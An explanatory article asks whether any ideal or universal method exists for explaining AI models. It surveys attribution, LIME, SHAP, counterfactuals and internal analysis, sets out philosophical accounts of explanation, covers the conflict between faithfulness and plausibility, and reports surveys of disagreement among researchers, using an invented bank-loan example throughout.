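# Is there an ideal or universal way to explain an AI model?

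## What is an explanation method, and what would make one ideal or universal?

An explanation method is a procedure that takes an AI model, and often one particular input to it, and returns an account of why the model behaves as it does. Researchers in explainable AI, also called interpretability, have built many such methods since the mid-2010s. Some return a number for each input feature, while others return a sentence or a diagram of a network's inner parts. Researchers have not agreed on what makes an explanation good, and two methods can give conflicting accounts of the same decision. Whether any explanation could be ideal is therefore an open question, and whether any single method could work in every case is a separate one.

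Explanation methods are needed because of how people make models. A trained model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure adjusts these numbers over many examples until the function's outputs fit the data. The program code describes only the arithmetic, such as multiplying inputs by parameters and adding the results. A network that scores loan applications and one that sorts photographs can run much the same code but differ in their parameters, which nobody wrote. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) adds that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms that training produces.

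High accuracy does not show that a model makes its predictions for sound reasons. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examines a classifier that told newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and got 94% of unseen posts right. The paper's explanation method traced the classifier's predictions to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no bearing on either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

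### The main families, applied to one loan

An imaginary bank scores each loan applicant by starting with 22 points, adding annual income in thousands of pounds, subtracting debts in thousands, and adding years in the current job. It lends to applicants who score 60 or more. One applicant earns £30,000, owes £12,000 and has held her job for five years. She scores 45, so the bank refuses her. The average applicant earns £45,000, owes £4,000, has been in the job for two years and scores 65.

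Short formulas, small decision trees and brief lists of if-then rules are **models simple enough to read directly**, so the model is its own explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should build models of this kind from the start when the stakes are high. Most other methods are post hoc, meaning they try to explain a finished model that is too large to read.

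**Feature attribution** gives each input feature a number for its influence on the output. The simplest way to calculate this number is to leave the feature out and measure how much the output changes. But the formula requires a value for income, so leaving income out means replacing it with another value. The reference input used to represent a feature's absence is called the baseline. If the baseline is the average applicant, replacing the applicant's income of £30,000 with the average of £45,000 raises her score from 45 to 60, so her income accounts for −15. Her debts account for −8 and her years in the job for +3. These attributions satisfy a property called completeness, which means they add up to the difference between her score and the baseline's, in this case −20.

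The baseline doesn't have to be the average, though. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists other common choices: an input of all zeros, a draw from the training data, or something suited to the type of data, such as a blurred copy of an image. An applicant with all zeros would score 22, and using her as the baseline would give quite different numbers.

| Feature | Refused applicant | Average applicant | Slope of the score | Attribution, average baseline | Attribution, all-zero baseline |
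|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (£ thousand) | 30 | 45 | +1 | −15 | +30 |
| Debts (£ thousand) | 12 | 4 | −1 | −8 | −12 |
| Years in job | 5 | 2 | +1 | +3 | +5 |
| Score, or sum of attributions | 45 | 65 | | −20 | +23 |

Her income counts against her under one baseline and in her favour under the other. Both calculations can be correct because they compare her with different people. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that anyone who publishes attributions should state them.

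Gradient methods, which need no baseline, use the slope in the table's fourth column: how fast the output changes as a feature changes, measured at the input in question. They go wrong where the function is flat. If a bank's score rose with income up to £60,000 and then levelled off, the slope for someone earning £90,000 would be zero, and income would get no credit for a score it had done much to raise. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed Integrated Gradients to avoid this. Their method moves in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, averages the slope along the way, and multiplies that average by the distance the feature has travelled:

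$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the model and $i$ is the index of the feature. The attributions always satisfy completeness. In the loan formula, the slope for income is 1 all along the line and income is 15 below the average, so its attribution is again −15.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, replaces the model with a simple stand-in. It makes many altered copies of the input by switching parts of it off, runs the model on each copy, and fits a short weighted sum to the results, with the copies closest to the original counting most. The weights are the explanation. For the refused applicant, LIME would return a short list in which her income and debts count against her.

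SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses the Shapley value, a 1953 rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes a calculation that starts from the model's average output and reveals the applicant's features one at a time, noting how the expected output changes at each step. The order can affect these changes, so SHAP averages over every possible order. Order makes no difference for the invented bank, whose formula only adds and subtracts, and SHAP, Integrated Gradients and leaving features out all reproduce the column of attributions against the average. Order would matter if the bank counted debts only against people earning under £40,000, because the effect of revealing the debts would then depend on whether the income was already known.

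A **rationale** is a set of input features identified as the ones that mattered, without a number for each. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained a network to pick out a few words of a text that suffice for nearly the same prediction as the whole. For a beer review with a five-star rating for looks, the words might be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". In the loan case, if we keep the applicant's income and set everything else to the average, the score is 50. The bank still refuses, so income alone is a sufficient rationale for the refusal. Debts alone would also be sufficient, with a score of 57.

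A **counterfactual explanation** says what change to the input would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the form in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, using the example of a loan that a bank refused at an income of £30,000 and would have granted at £45,000. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different result next time, and none of these requires the bank to disclose its model's internal logic. The same rise in income would have changed the invented bank's decision. There are usually several counterfactuals to choose from, and this applicant could also have reached 60 by clearing her debts and staying three more years in her job.

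**Internal analysis** looks at what happens between input and output, so it applies only to models with intermediate steps to examine. Suppose the bank switches to a neural network. Its units produce numbers, called activations, while processing an input. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on these activations to test whether they contain some piece of information. It might show that they contain the applicant's approximate age, which was not on the form. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations down into many candidate features, only a few of which are active at once. People can recognise and label some of these features. A circuit is a part of the network said to carry out a particular behaviour, such as the units and connections that turn high debt into a lower score. Finding information inside a network does not prove that the network uses it. To support the claim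 that it does, Barez and colleagues require an intervention, such as disabling a component and checking whether the output changes.

Finally, some explanations are **written in plain language**. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes free-text reasons for a prediction from chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step text a language model produces before its answer. The refused applicant might receive a letter with the sentence "You have not been in your job long enough."

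### Faithfulness and plausibility

That sentence sounds reasonable but is false, because her five years in the job raised her score above what an average applicant's two years would have given her. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people, whether or not it is faithful. They imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, since legal consequences depend on it. Plain-language explanations are especially likely to be plausible but unfaithful, because many believable stories can fit any one behaviour,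 as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out.

Faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is fully faithful if the model's whole behaviour can be recovered from it. Ribeiro and colleagues thought this was often impossible for anything short of a complete description of the model. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, this is because an explanation is an approximation and so loses information. They suggest that researchers ask whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given model and task.

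### One output or the whole model

A local explanation concerns a single output, and a global one describes the behaviour of the entire model. The refused applicant's attributions are local, since another applicant would get different numbers. The bank's formula is global. It is easy to get from one to the other with a formula this simple, but a neural network may respond to income differently at £30,000 than at £90,000. Ribeiro and colleagues caution that a feature can matter a great deal overall but very little in a particular case, or the reverse.

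The two kinds of explanation grew out of different research programmes. According to Sharkey and colleagues, attribution methods arose when people with large networks wanted to know why a model had made a particular decision. Later researchers studied network internals to learn how a model solves a whole class of problems. In practice, the second programme still partly involves explaining single outputs. Barez and colleagues note that most current methods for finding circuits in language models trace the computation behind one specific token, a word or piece of a word.

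### Ideal and universal

An ideal explanation would meet every standard people have for a good explanation, so no other explanation would be better in any respect. Whether one can exist depends on what those standards are and whether a single explanation can meet them all. A universal method would give good explanations for every model, task and purpose. A method can be general in one of these ways but not the others, for example by working for every model but only for some tasks.

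The easiest kind of universality to picture is a method that works on every model. LIME needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it can run on any model, which is what "model-agnostic" in its name means. Integrated Gradients needs slopes, so it isn't useful for a decision tree, whose output changes in jumps. A sparse autoencoder needs access to a network's activations. But a method can run on a model and still explain it poorly. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME's weighted sum may not be faithful to a model that is highly non-linear even close to the input being explained.

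A method may also work for some kinds of task and data but not others. For images, LIME reports which patches of the picture counted towards a label. A model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro" responds to a tint that covers the whole picture, which no list of patches can express. For text, Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a method might be faithful enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions.

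"Universal" could also mean suited to every purpose. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) argue in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* that no single approach always works best, using a bank's loan model as an example. A loan officer checking a recommendation may want to see similar past applicants, a refused applicant wants to know what to change, and an executive wants assurance that the model is reasonable in general. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, list the belief in one best technique as one of their field's persistent misconceptions.

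The invented bank shows that a method can produce an ideal explanation in one case without being universal. Lundberg and Lee remark that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, so we can assume for argument's sake that the bank's one-line formula is an ideal explanation of its decisions. The method that produced this explanation was to print the model. Printing a network of a billion parameters would produce a billion numbers, which would be perfectly faithful but useless to the applicant, the loan officer and the executive.

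A method would be universal if it gave everybody an explanation good enough for their needs, whatever the model and the data. None of its explanations would have to be ideal. For the refused applicant, it might return the three attributions against the average, which would serve her well enough, although the printed formula is more faithful and hardly longer. It is also possible that every case has an ideal explanation but each one takes a different method to find.

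## What are the rival standards for a good explanation?

The standards for an ideal explanation come from two traditions. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s over what counts as an explanation. AI researchers mostly work with a list of desirable properties, such as faithfulness and simplicity, that often conflict. Sokol and Flach (2021) complain in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* that their field still has no agreed terms or criteria, and that researchers judge new methods by ad hoc measures.

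### What philosophers ask of an explanation

Hempel and Oppenheim argued in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) that we explain an event by deducing it from general laws and the conditions that came before it. The laws must be necessary for the deduction, and the premises must be testable and true. For example, when a mercury thermometer is plunged into hot water, the mercury drops briefly and then rises. The laws of heat explain both movements. The glass warms and expands first, making more room for the mercury, which then warms too and expands more than the glass did.

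For the refused loan applicant, the premises would be the bank's scoring formula, its cut-off of 60 and her three figures, and the refusal follows from them. The formula applies to every applicant, though it isn't a law of nature. Hempel and Oppenheim also thought that a full explanation would have let someone predict the event. "We refused you because of your debts" fails that test, since somebody with the same debts, the same five years in a job and an income of £60,000 would score 75 and get the loan.

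The trouble is that deductions can run backwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes a famous counterexample, in which the height of a flagpole and the angle of the sun explain the length of the pole's shadow. We can also deduce the height from the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Similarly, we could work out the applicant's income from her score, her debts and her years in the job, but it would be absurd to give this as the reason she earns £30,000.

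Wesley Salmon concluded that explanations have to cite causes. In his 1984 account, we explain an event by tracing the physical processes that led to it and the points where those processes met and changed one another, as when two billiard balls collide. For the loan, this would mean following the applicant's figures from the form through each step of the arithmetic to the refusal, and for a neural network, following the activations through every layer.

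Christopher Hitchcock objected in 1995 that such a trace doesn't show which parts of it matter. A cue ball carries chalk from the cue as well as momentum, but only the momentum explains where the next ball goes. Likewise, the applicant's reference number travels through the bank's software alongside her income. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even a perfect trace can leave something out. If we followed every molecule of a gas as it expanded into a larger container, we still wouldn't learn that a great many other paths would have led to the same final pressure.

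Philip Kitcher observed in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989) that the main rivals to Hempel's account all try to keep some part of it. Kitcher kept the deductions and asked how many facts they cover. On his view, scientists explain by using the same few patterns of argument to derive many different facts, as Newton did when he applied the same laws to falling objects and planets. The bank's formula does well by this standard because it accounts for every decision the bank makes. Buijsman suggests in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (2023) that AI researchers could also look for patterns that hold across several models.

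However, unification doesn't determine which of two facts explains the other. Astronomers can use Newton's laws to calculate the planets' future positions from their present ones, or their present positions from their future ones. Both calculations use the same laws and the same kinds of fact, so they are equally unified. Yet we usually think that the earlier positions explain the later ones, and not the reverse.

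In James Woodward's 2003 account, an explanation shows how an outcome would change if someone intervened. To explain why a variable $Y$ has the value $y$, we need the actual value $x$ of some other variable $X$ and a generalisation $G$ that relates changes in $X$ to changes in $Y$. $G$ must be at least roughly true. It must give $y$ when someone sets $X$ to $x$, and it must correctly give a different value $y'$ for at least one other setting $x'$. The bank's formula meets these conditions. If we set the applicant's income to £40,000, her score becomes 55, and at £45,000 it becomes 60 and she gets the loan.

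An intervention in Woodward's sense changes $Y$ only through $X$. Suppose the applicant moves to a better-paid job that raises her income to £45,000. She loses her five years in her old job, scores 55, and the bank refuses her again. She has changed two inputs, so her case doesn't contradict what the formula implies about income alone. The usual objection is that the definition is circular, because Woodward uses interventions to define causes and causes to define interventions. Buijsman acknowledges that the definition relies on a prior understanding of cause. The circularity matters less for software than elsewhere, since a programmer can change one field on the form and run the model again.

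Van Fraassen's *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (1980) defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. In its example, a guest at a French country house asks why a tower has to cast such a long shadow over the terrace. His host replies that he built the tower 175 feet high, one foot for each year since Marie Antoinette's birth, and that the height determines the shadow. A housemaid says he chose that height so the shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love to a woman he later killed. Her answer reverses the host's explanation by using the shadow to explain the height.

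For van Fraassen, a why-question asks why one thing happened rather than some set of alternatives, and the context determines both the alternatives and what kind of information is relevant. "Why did the bank refuse me?" might mean "rather than my colleague, who earns the same", in which case the colleague's lower debts could be the answer. It might also mean "rather than offering me a smaller loan", in which case the formula doesn't help. Kitcher and Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen put no limit on what could be relevant, so that in some context the positions of the planets would explain when a person died. He could reply that modern science rules out astrology, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an explanation would then be little more than whatever current science accepts as one. That wouldn't help scientists who disagree about whether a theory explains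 something.

### How AI researchers have used these accounts

Woodward's account also ranks explanations. An explanation is better, or deeper, if it answers more questions about what would have happened if things had been different, and answers them more accurately. Buijsman notes that a typical counterfactual explanation does poorly by this measure, because it describes one case with a different outcome and gives no rule for the cases in between. An applicant who learns only that £45,000 would have been enough can't tell what would happen if her debts rose as well. Heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affected a classifier's output, leave out even more, because they show which areas are important but not why.

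Abstraction can also make an explanation deeper. Woodward's example is a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. "It pecked because the card was red" is better than "it pecked because the card was scarlet", since it also covers crimson cards. But an explanation can also be too abstract. "It pecked because something stimulated it", where the stimulus could be a red card, food or a tickle on the chin, covers more cases but is less informative about this one. So the best explanation uses the most general terms that don't bring in irrelevant alternatives.

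An explanation's scope can extend beyond a single model. One image classifier recognised tench by the fingers holding them, because anglers like to hold this fish up for photographs. We could explain one of its outputs by pointing to the fingers in that picture, or by saying that models often rely on anything that reliably accompanies the right answer in their training data. The second explanation also accounts for many other models' mistakes, but it is less exact about any one output, so widening an explanation's scope can reduce its accuracy.

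Van Fraassen's idea that explanations involve a contrast has support from outside philosophy. In 2019, the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed research on explanation in psychology and other social sciences. He reported that people want to know why one thing happened rather than another, pick out one or two causes instead of asking for all of them, and find causes more satisfying than probabilities. He also found that people explain things as part of a conversation and adjust their explanations to what the listener already believes. Buijsman borrows an example of contrast from the philosopher Peter Lipton, who asked his three-year-old son why he had thrown his food on the floor. The boy said he was full. That explained why he threw the food instead of eating it, but not why he threw it instead of leaving it on his plate.

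Feature attribution already includes a contrast, because it compares the model's output with a baseline. The refused applicant's attributions explain why she scored 45 rather than the average of 65. If she wants to know why the bank refused her rather than her sister, her sister should be the baseline. Buijsman objects that current tools don't let people choose the contrast they care about. Sokol and Flach give the audience a larger role by defining explainability in terms of the understanding it produces in particular people, given what they already know.

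### The explanatory virtues framework

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) combines several philosophical accounts into a checklist for mechanistic interpretability, the study of the causal mechanisms inside neural networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi wanted a principled way to choose between explanations because two research groups had published seemingly valid but contradictory accounts of how the same model did a task. In their framework, an explanation must first be about the network itself, refer to real parts of it, describe a step-by-step causal chain and yield testable predictions. They then compare the explanations that qualify on "explanatory virtues", properties they regard as signs of truth.

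| Virtue | What it requires | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The explanation makes the observed behaviour probable | Bayesian, Kuhn |
| Precision | It rules out much that could have happened | Bayesian |
| Prior probability | It fits with existing knowledge | Bayesian |
| Co-explanation and unification | It connects observations instead of treating each one alone | Bayesian, Kuhn |
| Consistency | It contains no contradictions | Kuhn |
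| Simplicity | It has few parts, or a short description | Kuhn |
| Fruitfulness | It predicts things nobody used in forming it | Kuhn |
| Falsifiability | Observations could prove it wrong | Popper, Deutsch |
| Being hard to vary | Nobody could improve it by a small adjustment | Deutsch |
| Lawfulness | It appeals to general laws or principles | Hempel |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give formulas for most of these. Co-explanation, for instance, compares the probability of all the observations together with the product of their separate probabilities:

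$$\text{CoEx}(E) = \log \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}$$

Here $E$ is the explanation and each $x_i$ is an observation. The result is above zero when the explanation makes the observations more likely to occur together than if they were independent. An explanation is hard to vary when no small edit to it would raise $\log P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E) - k(E)$, where $k$ measures complexity. Adding a clause to account for one poorly fitting observation therefore raises this score only if it improves the fit by more than it adds in complexity.

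These formulas are easier to write than to apply. They require the probability of the model's behaviour given the explanation, which is clear enough for a proposed scoring formula but not for a heat map. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves assess methods by judgement, using a written rubric. They consider four:

- Clustering sorts inputs or activations into groups and treats a typical member as representative of each. It gives testable predictions, and researchers can make it simpler by using fewer groups, but it describes no causal mechanism.
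- Sparse autoencoders also give testable predictions, and researchers judge them mainly on accuracy and simplicity. Their explanations may be too easy to vary, because some of the features have little effect on what the model does and researchers can keep adding more.
- Circuits do well on causal detail and on testing by intervention. But researchers usually study them one at a time, with few general principles about which circuits to expect or how they relate.
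- Compact proofs evaluate explanations that come from elsewhere. A researcher uses the explanation to prove that the model's accuracy is at least a certain figure. Better explanations allow a higher figure or a proof that takes less computation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because these proofs take so many of the virtues into account, but nobody yet knows how to get informative proofs for much larger models. The two authors find that researchers often neglect simplicity, unification, co-explanation and lawfulness. They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues when choosing between explanations, but accept that virtues can conflict and that researchers with different aims may weigh them differently. Their framework can therefore show that one explanation is worse than another on every virtue, but it can't always determine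 which explanation is best.

### The working criteria and where they conflict

AI researchers more often use a shorter list, drawn partly from these philosophical ideas and partly from the practical problems of testing explanation methods. For each criterion, the right-hand column below gives an explanation of the loan decision that would fail it.

| Criterion | What it requires | An explanation that fails |
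|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | It accurately represents what the model does | "You have not been in your job long enough" |
| Plausibility | People find it convincing | A true report that a network marked her down for typing her name in capitals |
| Simplicity | People can take it in | A printout of a network's billion parameters |
| Robustness | Similar inputs to one model get similar explanations | One that blames debts at an income of £30,000 and job history at £30,100 |
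| Stability | It stays the same when the bank retrains the model on the same data | One that blames income before retraining and debts afterwards |
| Completeness | The attributions add up to the difference from the baseline output | −15 for income and −8 for debts, with nothing for years in the job |
| Usefulness | It helps someone do what they need to do | "Twenty years in your job would have been enough" |

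Some authors use "completeness" to mean how widely an explanation applies, while others use it to mean whether a circuit contains every part that contributes.

The bank's formula can satisfy nearly everyone because it is so simple. With more complicated models, **faithfulness and simplicity** tend to conflict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe an extreme case, the "straightforward explanation", which records every calculation a network performs on an input. It is accurate, precise and testable, and it proves that the input produces the output. But it compresses nothing, makes no new predictions and treats each input separately. Researchers looking for circuits similarly can't always find one that behaves like the whole network, includes every part that contributes and excludes the rest.

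**Robustness** can conflict with faithfulness when a small change in the input makes the model's output jump. Suppose again that the bank counts debts only against people who earn under £40,000. Two applicants each owe £12,000 and have been in their jobs for five years, but one earns £39,900 and the other £40,100. Losing 12 points for her debts leaves the lower earner with 54.9, too low to get the loan. The other applicant loses no points for hers and gets the loan with 67.1. Faithful explanations of the two decisions have to be very different even though the applicants are nearly identical, because if the explanations were similar, at least one would be misleading.

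**Stability** creates the same problem across models. If the bank retrains its neural network from a different random starting point, the new network may be just as accurate but rely more on job history and less on income. An explanation that stayed the same would be wrong about one of the two networks. We can reasonably demand robustness and stability only where the model's behaviour hasn't changed. Otherwise, the bank may need to know about a change in the explanation.

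**Completeness** doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. We could attribute the whole 20-point gap between the applicant and the average to her years in the job, and nothing to her income or debts. The numbers would still add up, even though her time in the job raised her score. Completeness is also hard to combine with simplicity when a model has hundreds of inputs, because a letter that lists the three largest attributions will rarely account for the full difference. Researchers have proved that no method can satisfy certain combinations of criteria.

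### Faithfulness against plausibility

The conflict between faithfulness and plausibility is more serious because people can easily mistake one for the other. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should never test faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right. To judge faithfulness, people would have to know how the model reached its output, and then they wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing an explanation with one a person wrote for the same case doesn't help, because the person's version reflects how people think the decision should be made.

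They also warn against treating usefulness as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting words in a text. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, so they make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

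Preferring plausible explanations can also hide faults. One explanation of Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier listed the words "Posting" and "Host", which revealed that the classifier had learned the wrong thing. Anyone choosing the more convincing explanation would have rejected this one in favour of one that mentioned God or the Bible. Researchers who adjusted their methods until people liked the results would tend to miss discoveries like this.

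Research on the internal workings of neural networks has the same weakness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite three studies in which explanations that seemed plausible could turn out to be incomplete or to match nothing in the model.

Durán and Jongsma take the worry further. As Buijsman describes their argument, a heat map or decision tree gives users an appealing picture but no good reason to believe that it represents the model. To have such a reason, users would need to check the explanation method, then check whatever they used to check it, and so on without end. Buijsman replies that for some explanations the checking stops quickly. For example, we can confirm a counterfactual by changing the input and running the model again. Jacovi and Goldberg's argument is therefore a reason not to judge faithfulness by eye, but it doesn't show that faithfulness is impossible to test.

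Buijsman also describes how people can draw plausible but false conclusions from a faithful explanation. A heat map may correctly mark the area of a photograph that affected the model's output, but a viewer who sees a shovel there will assume that the model recognised a shovel, when it may have responded only to the colour. Designers can't prevent this mistake just by making the explanation more accurate.

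Plausibility still has value. An explanation that nobody believes won't change what a loan officer does, even if it is true, and a teaching tool may need a convincing justification more than an account of its own workings. Jacovi and Goldberg object to researchers measuring plausibility and reporting it as faithfulness. For the refused applicant, a convincing but false explanation is worse than a true one that puzzles her, because it may lead her to stay in her job for years to fix a problem she never had.

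### Do the philosophical accounts contradict one another?

The rival standards often answer different questions about the same decision. Salmon wanted to know how an event came about, Woodward wanted to know what would have changed it, and Kitcher wanted to know what it has in common with other events. The bank's formula and the applicant's figures largely answer all three questions, and they also satisfy Hempel's demand for a deduction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Salmon came to advocate a "rapprochement" between his causal account and the idea of unification. Supporters of the older accounts can also accept van Fraassen's contrasts, since choosing a contrast specifies what needs explaining.

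But the accounts conflict over some explanations. Imagine a decision tree that gives the same answer as the bank's neural network for every possible applicant, but by different steps. By Kitcher's standard, the tree could explain the network's decisions, because it lets us derive all of them from one set of rules. By Woodward's it could too, provided we ask only about changes to the application form. By Salmon's it couldn't, because it describes nothing that happened inside the network. This conflict shows that the definition of faithfulness is ambiguous, since "what the model does" can mean the outputs it gives, which the tree matches perfectly, or the steps it takes, which the tree doesn't match.

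They also disagree about whether an explanation can be good independently of anyone's question. Van Fraassen thought it couldn't. If he was right, there can be no ideal explanation of the refusal itself, only an ideal answer to each question about it. Hempel, Salmon and Kitcher all believed that explanation has a core that doesn't depend on the audience. The philosopher Peter Railton suggested that such a core might be an "ideal explanatory text" that contains everything relevant to why an event happened, from which people take the parts they need. For a large neural network, this text would be far too long for anyone to read, so it would fail the test of simplicity. People would see only extracts, and somebody would have to choose them.

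## How far do researchers disagree about what a good explanation is?

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, most of them academics, who had used post hoc explanation methods. Together they had used 40 different methods. Feature attribution was the most popular kind, but 24 mentions of it covered 16 techniques. Respondents more often chose a method because it was easy to use (53%) or popular (47%) than because it had been rigorously tested (29%), and 44% said they hadn't known how to check whether an explanation was good.

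The respondents also differed in how they checked their explanations. Most commonly, they compared them with expert knowledge (44%), while 35% used a quantitative metric and 24% did no check. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, comparing an explanation with expert knowledge measures its plausibility, not its faithfulness. Still, about three-quarters of the respondents said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. The sample is small, and people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to answer.

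This variety comes from at least three kinds of disagreement. Suppose two analysts at the bank argue about whether an explanation of the refusal is good. They may mean different things by "good explanation", in which case they need to define their terms. They may want the same things but rank them differently, so that one would give up some accuracy for brevity and the other wouldn't, in which case they need to decide what the explanation is for. Or they may disagree about whether the network used the applicant's debts at all, which only an experiment can settle.

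### What the papers test

Moshkovitz and colleagues also had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers on explainability from three large machine-learning conferences. The main contribution of 77% of the papers was a new method. Only 11% contained a formal definition of explainability, 56% reported a test of faithfulness and 11% reported a study with users. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. The answers reflect only what each paper claimed, so the 56% includes weak tests of faithfulness as well as strong ones.

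Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, reported a much lower figure for tests with people. Working with a librarian, they found 18,254 papers from the past decade with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. Only 253 of these also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation". They read all 253 and found that 128 reported testing an explanation method on people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

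This is probably an undercount, because the search would miss any paper that described its user study in other words or only in the main text. Suh and colleagues say that even a tenfold undercount would raise the share to only 7%. But other reviews suggest the undercount is that large or larger, at least for leading conferences. Moshkovitz and colleagues put the share at 11%, and a 2023 review of 300 papers by Nauta and colleagues put it at one in five. That review, which divides the quality of an explanation into twelve properties, also found that one paper in three offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that looked right.

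Some of the user studies were weak too. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues counted, 13 didn't report how many people took part. Many of the studies asked people little more than whether they thought a method was explainable, or whether they preferred the new explanation to an obviously bad one. Not every paper needs a user study, since a researcher who claims that a circuit carries out some behaviour has to test the network, not people. The low figures are a problem where researchers promise that their method will help people understand a model but never check whether it does.

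### Disagreement over meaning

*Systematic Literature Review* (2025), which covers explainable AI in education, lists 15 distinct definitions of "explainable AI". They differ even on whether it is a field of research, a set of tools and techniques, or an ability that machines have. In *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022) call "explanation" a "suitcase word", Marvin Minsky's phrase for a word that carries many meanings at once. They criticize AI researchers for switching between a technical sense of the word and the everyday one. A system can then produce something that meets the technical definition without giving its users any of the information they wanted.

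Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI*, tried to get experts to agree on a definition of explanation for medical AI. They used a Delphi study, in which a panel answers a questionnaire, the organisers revise it based on the answers, and the panel responds again. Of the 135 people invited, 39 took part, mainly clinicians and AI developers, with a smaller number of psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. In the first round, the panel rated fragments of published definitions. Many found this difficult and objected that no single definition could work, because the definition would depend on who needed the explanation and why.

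For the second round, the organisers proposed that an explanation is an output that helps the user achieve his or her purpose. This did better, with 69% rating it 5 or 6 out of 7, but it did so by being very broad. One participant pointed out that it didn't distinguish an explanation from a prediction. If the refused applicant only wants to know whether to try another bank, her score of 45 could count as an explanation of itself. The organisers then wrote a fuller definition using the panel's comments, but didn't put it to another vote.

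Researchers also use the same terms to mean different things. For Moshkovitz and colleagues, "completeness" means that an explanation covers enough of the model's behaviour for its purpose, rather than that attributions add up. Kyrimi and colleagues define "faithful" as matching the model's mapping from inputs to outputs, so they would count the decision tree as faithful even though it reaches the same answers as the bank's network by different steps.

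Attempts to sort the methods into types haven't produced a common vocabulary either. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 and found four ways of classifying methods. Some papers sort them by how they get information out of a model, some by what they produce, and some on several independent scales, such as local or global. The rest mix all of these. LIME could correctly go under "perturbation" in the first system, because it alters the input, and under "surrogate models" in the second, because it fits a simple stand-in for the model. Speith suggests that the first system suits people who develop methods and the second suits people choosing one for an application. A paper that presents its categories as mutually exclusive can mislead newcomers into taking them for facts about the methods.

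"Mechanistic" has caused more trouble because it has become the name of a community as well as a kind of research. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four senses of the word. The right-hand column below applies them to the probe from the loan example, which showed that the bank's network contained information about the applicant's age but did not show that the network used it.

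| Sense of "mechanistic" | What it covers | Does the age probe count? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network | No |
| Broad technical | Any research on a network's internals | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Work by the community that formed around the term | Only if a member did it |
| Broad cultural | All research on interpreting AI, especially language models | Yes |

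Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" around 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from other work on interpreting image classifiers, most of which used heat maps. The term then spread to research on language models, where an older community was already studying network internals. Many of the newcomers came to the subject because they worried about catastrophic risk from AI, and they mostly published on blogs and forums. By 2022, one popular guide to the field avoided a strict definition and described mechanistic work as having a distinct culture and "research taste".

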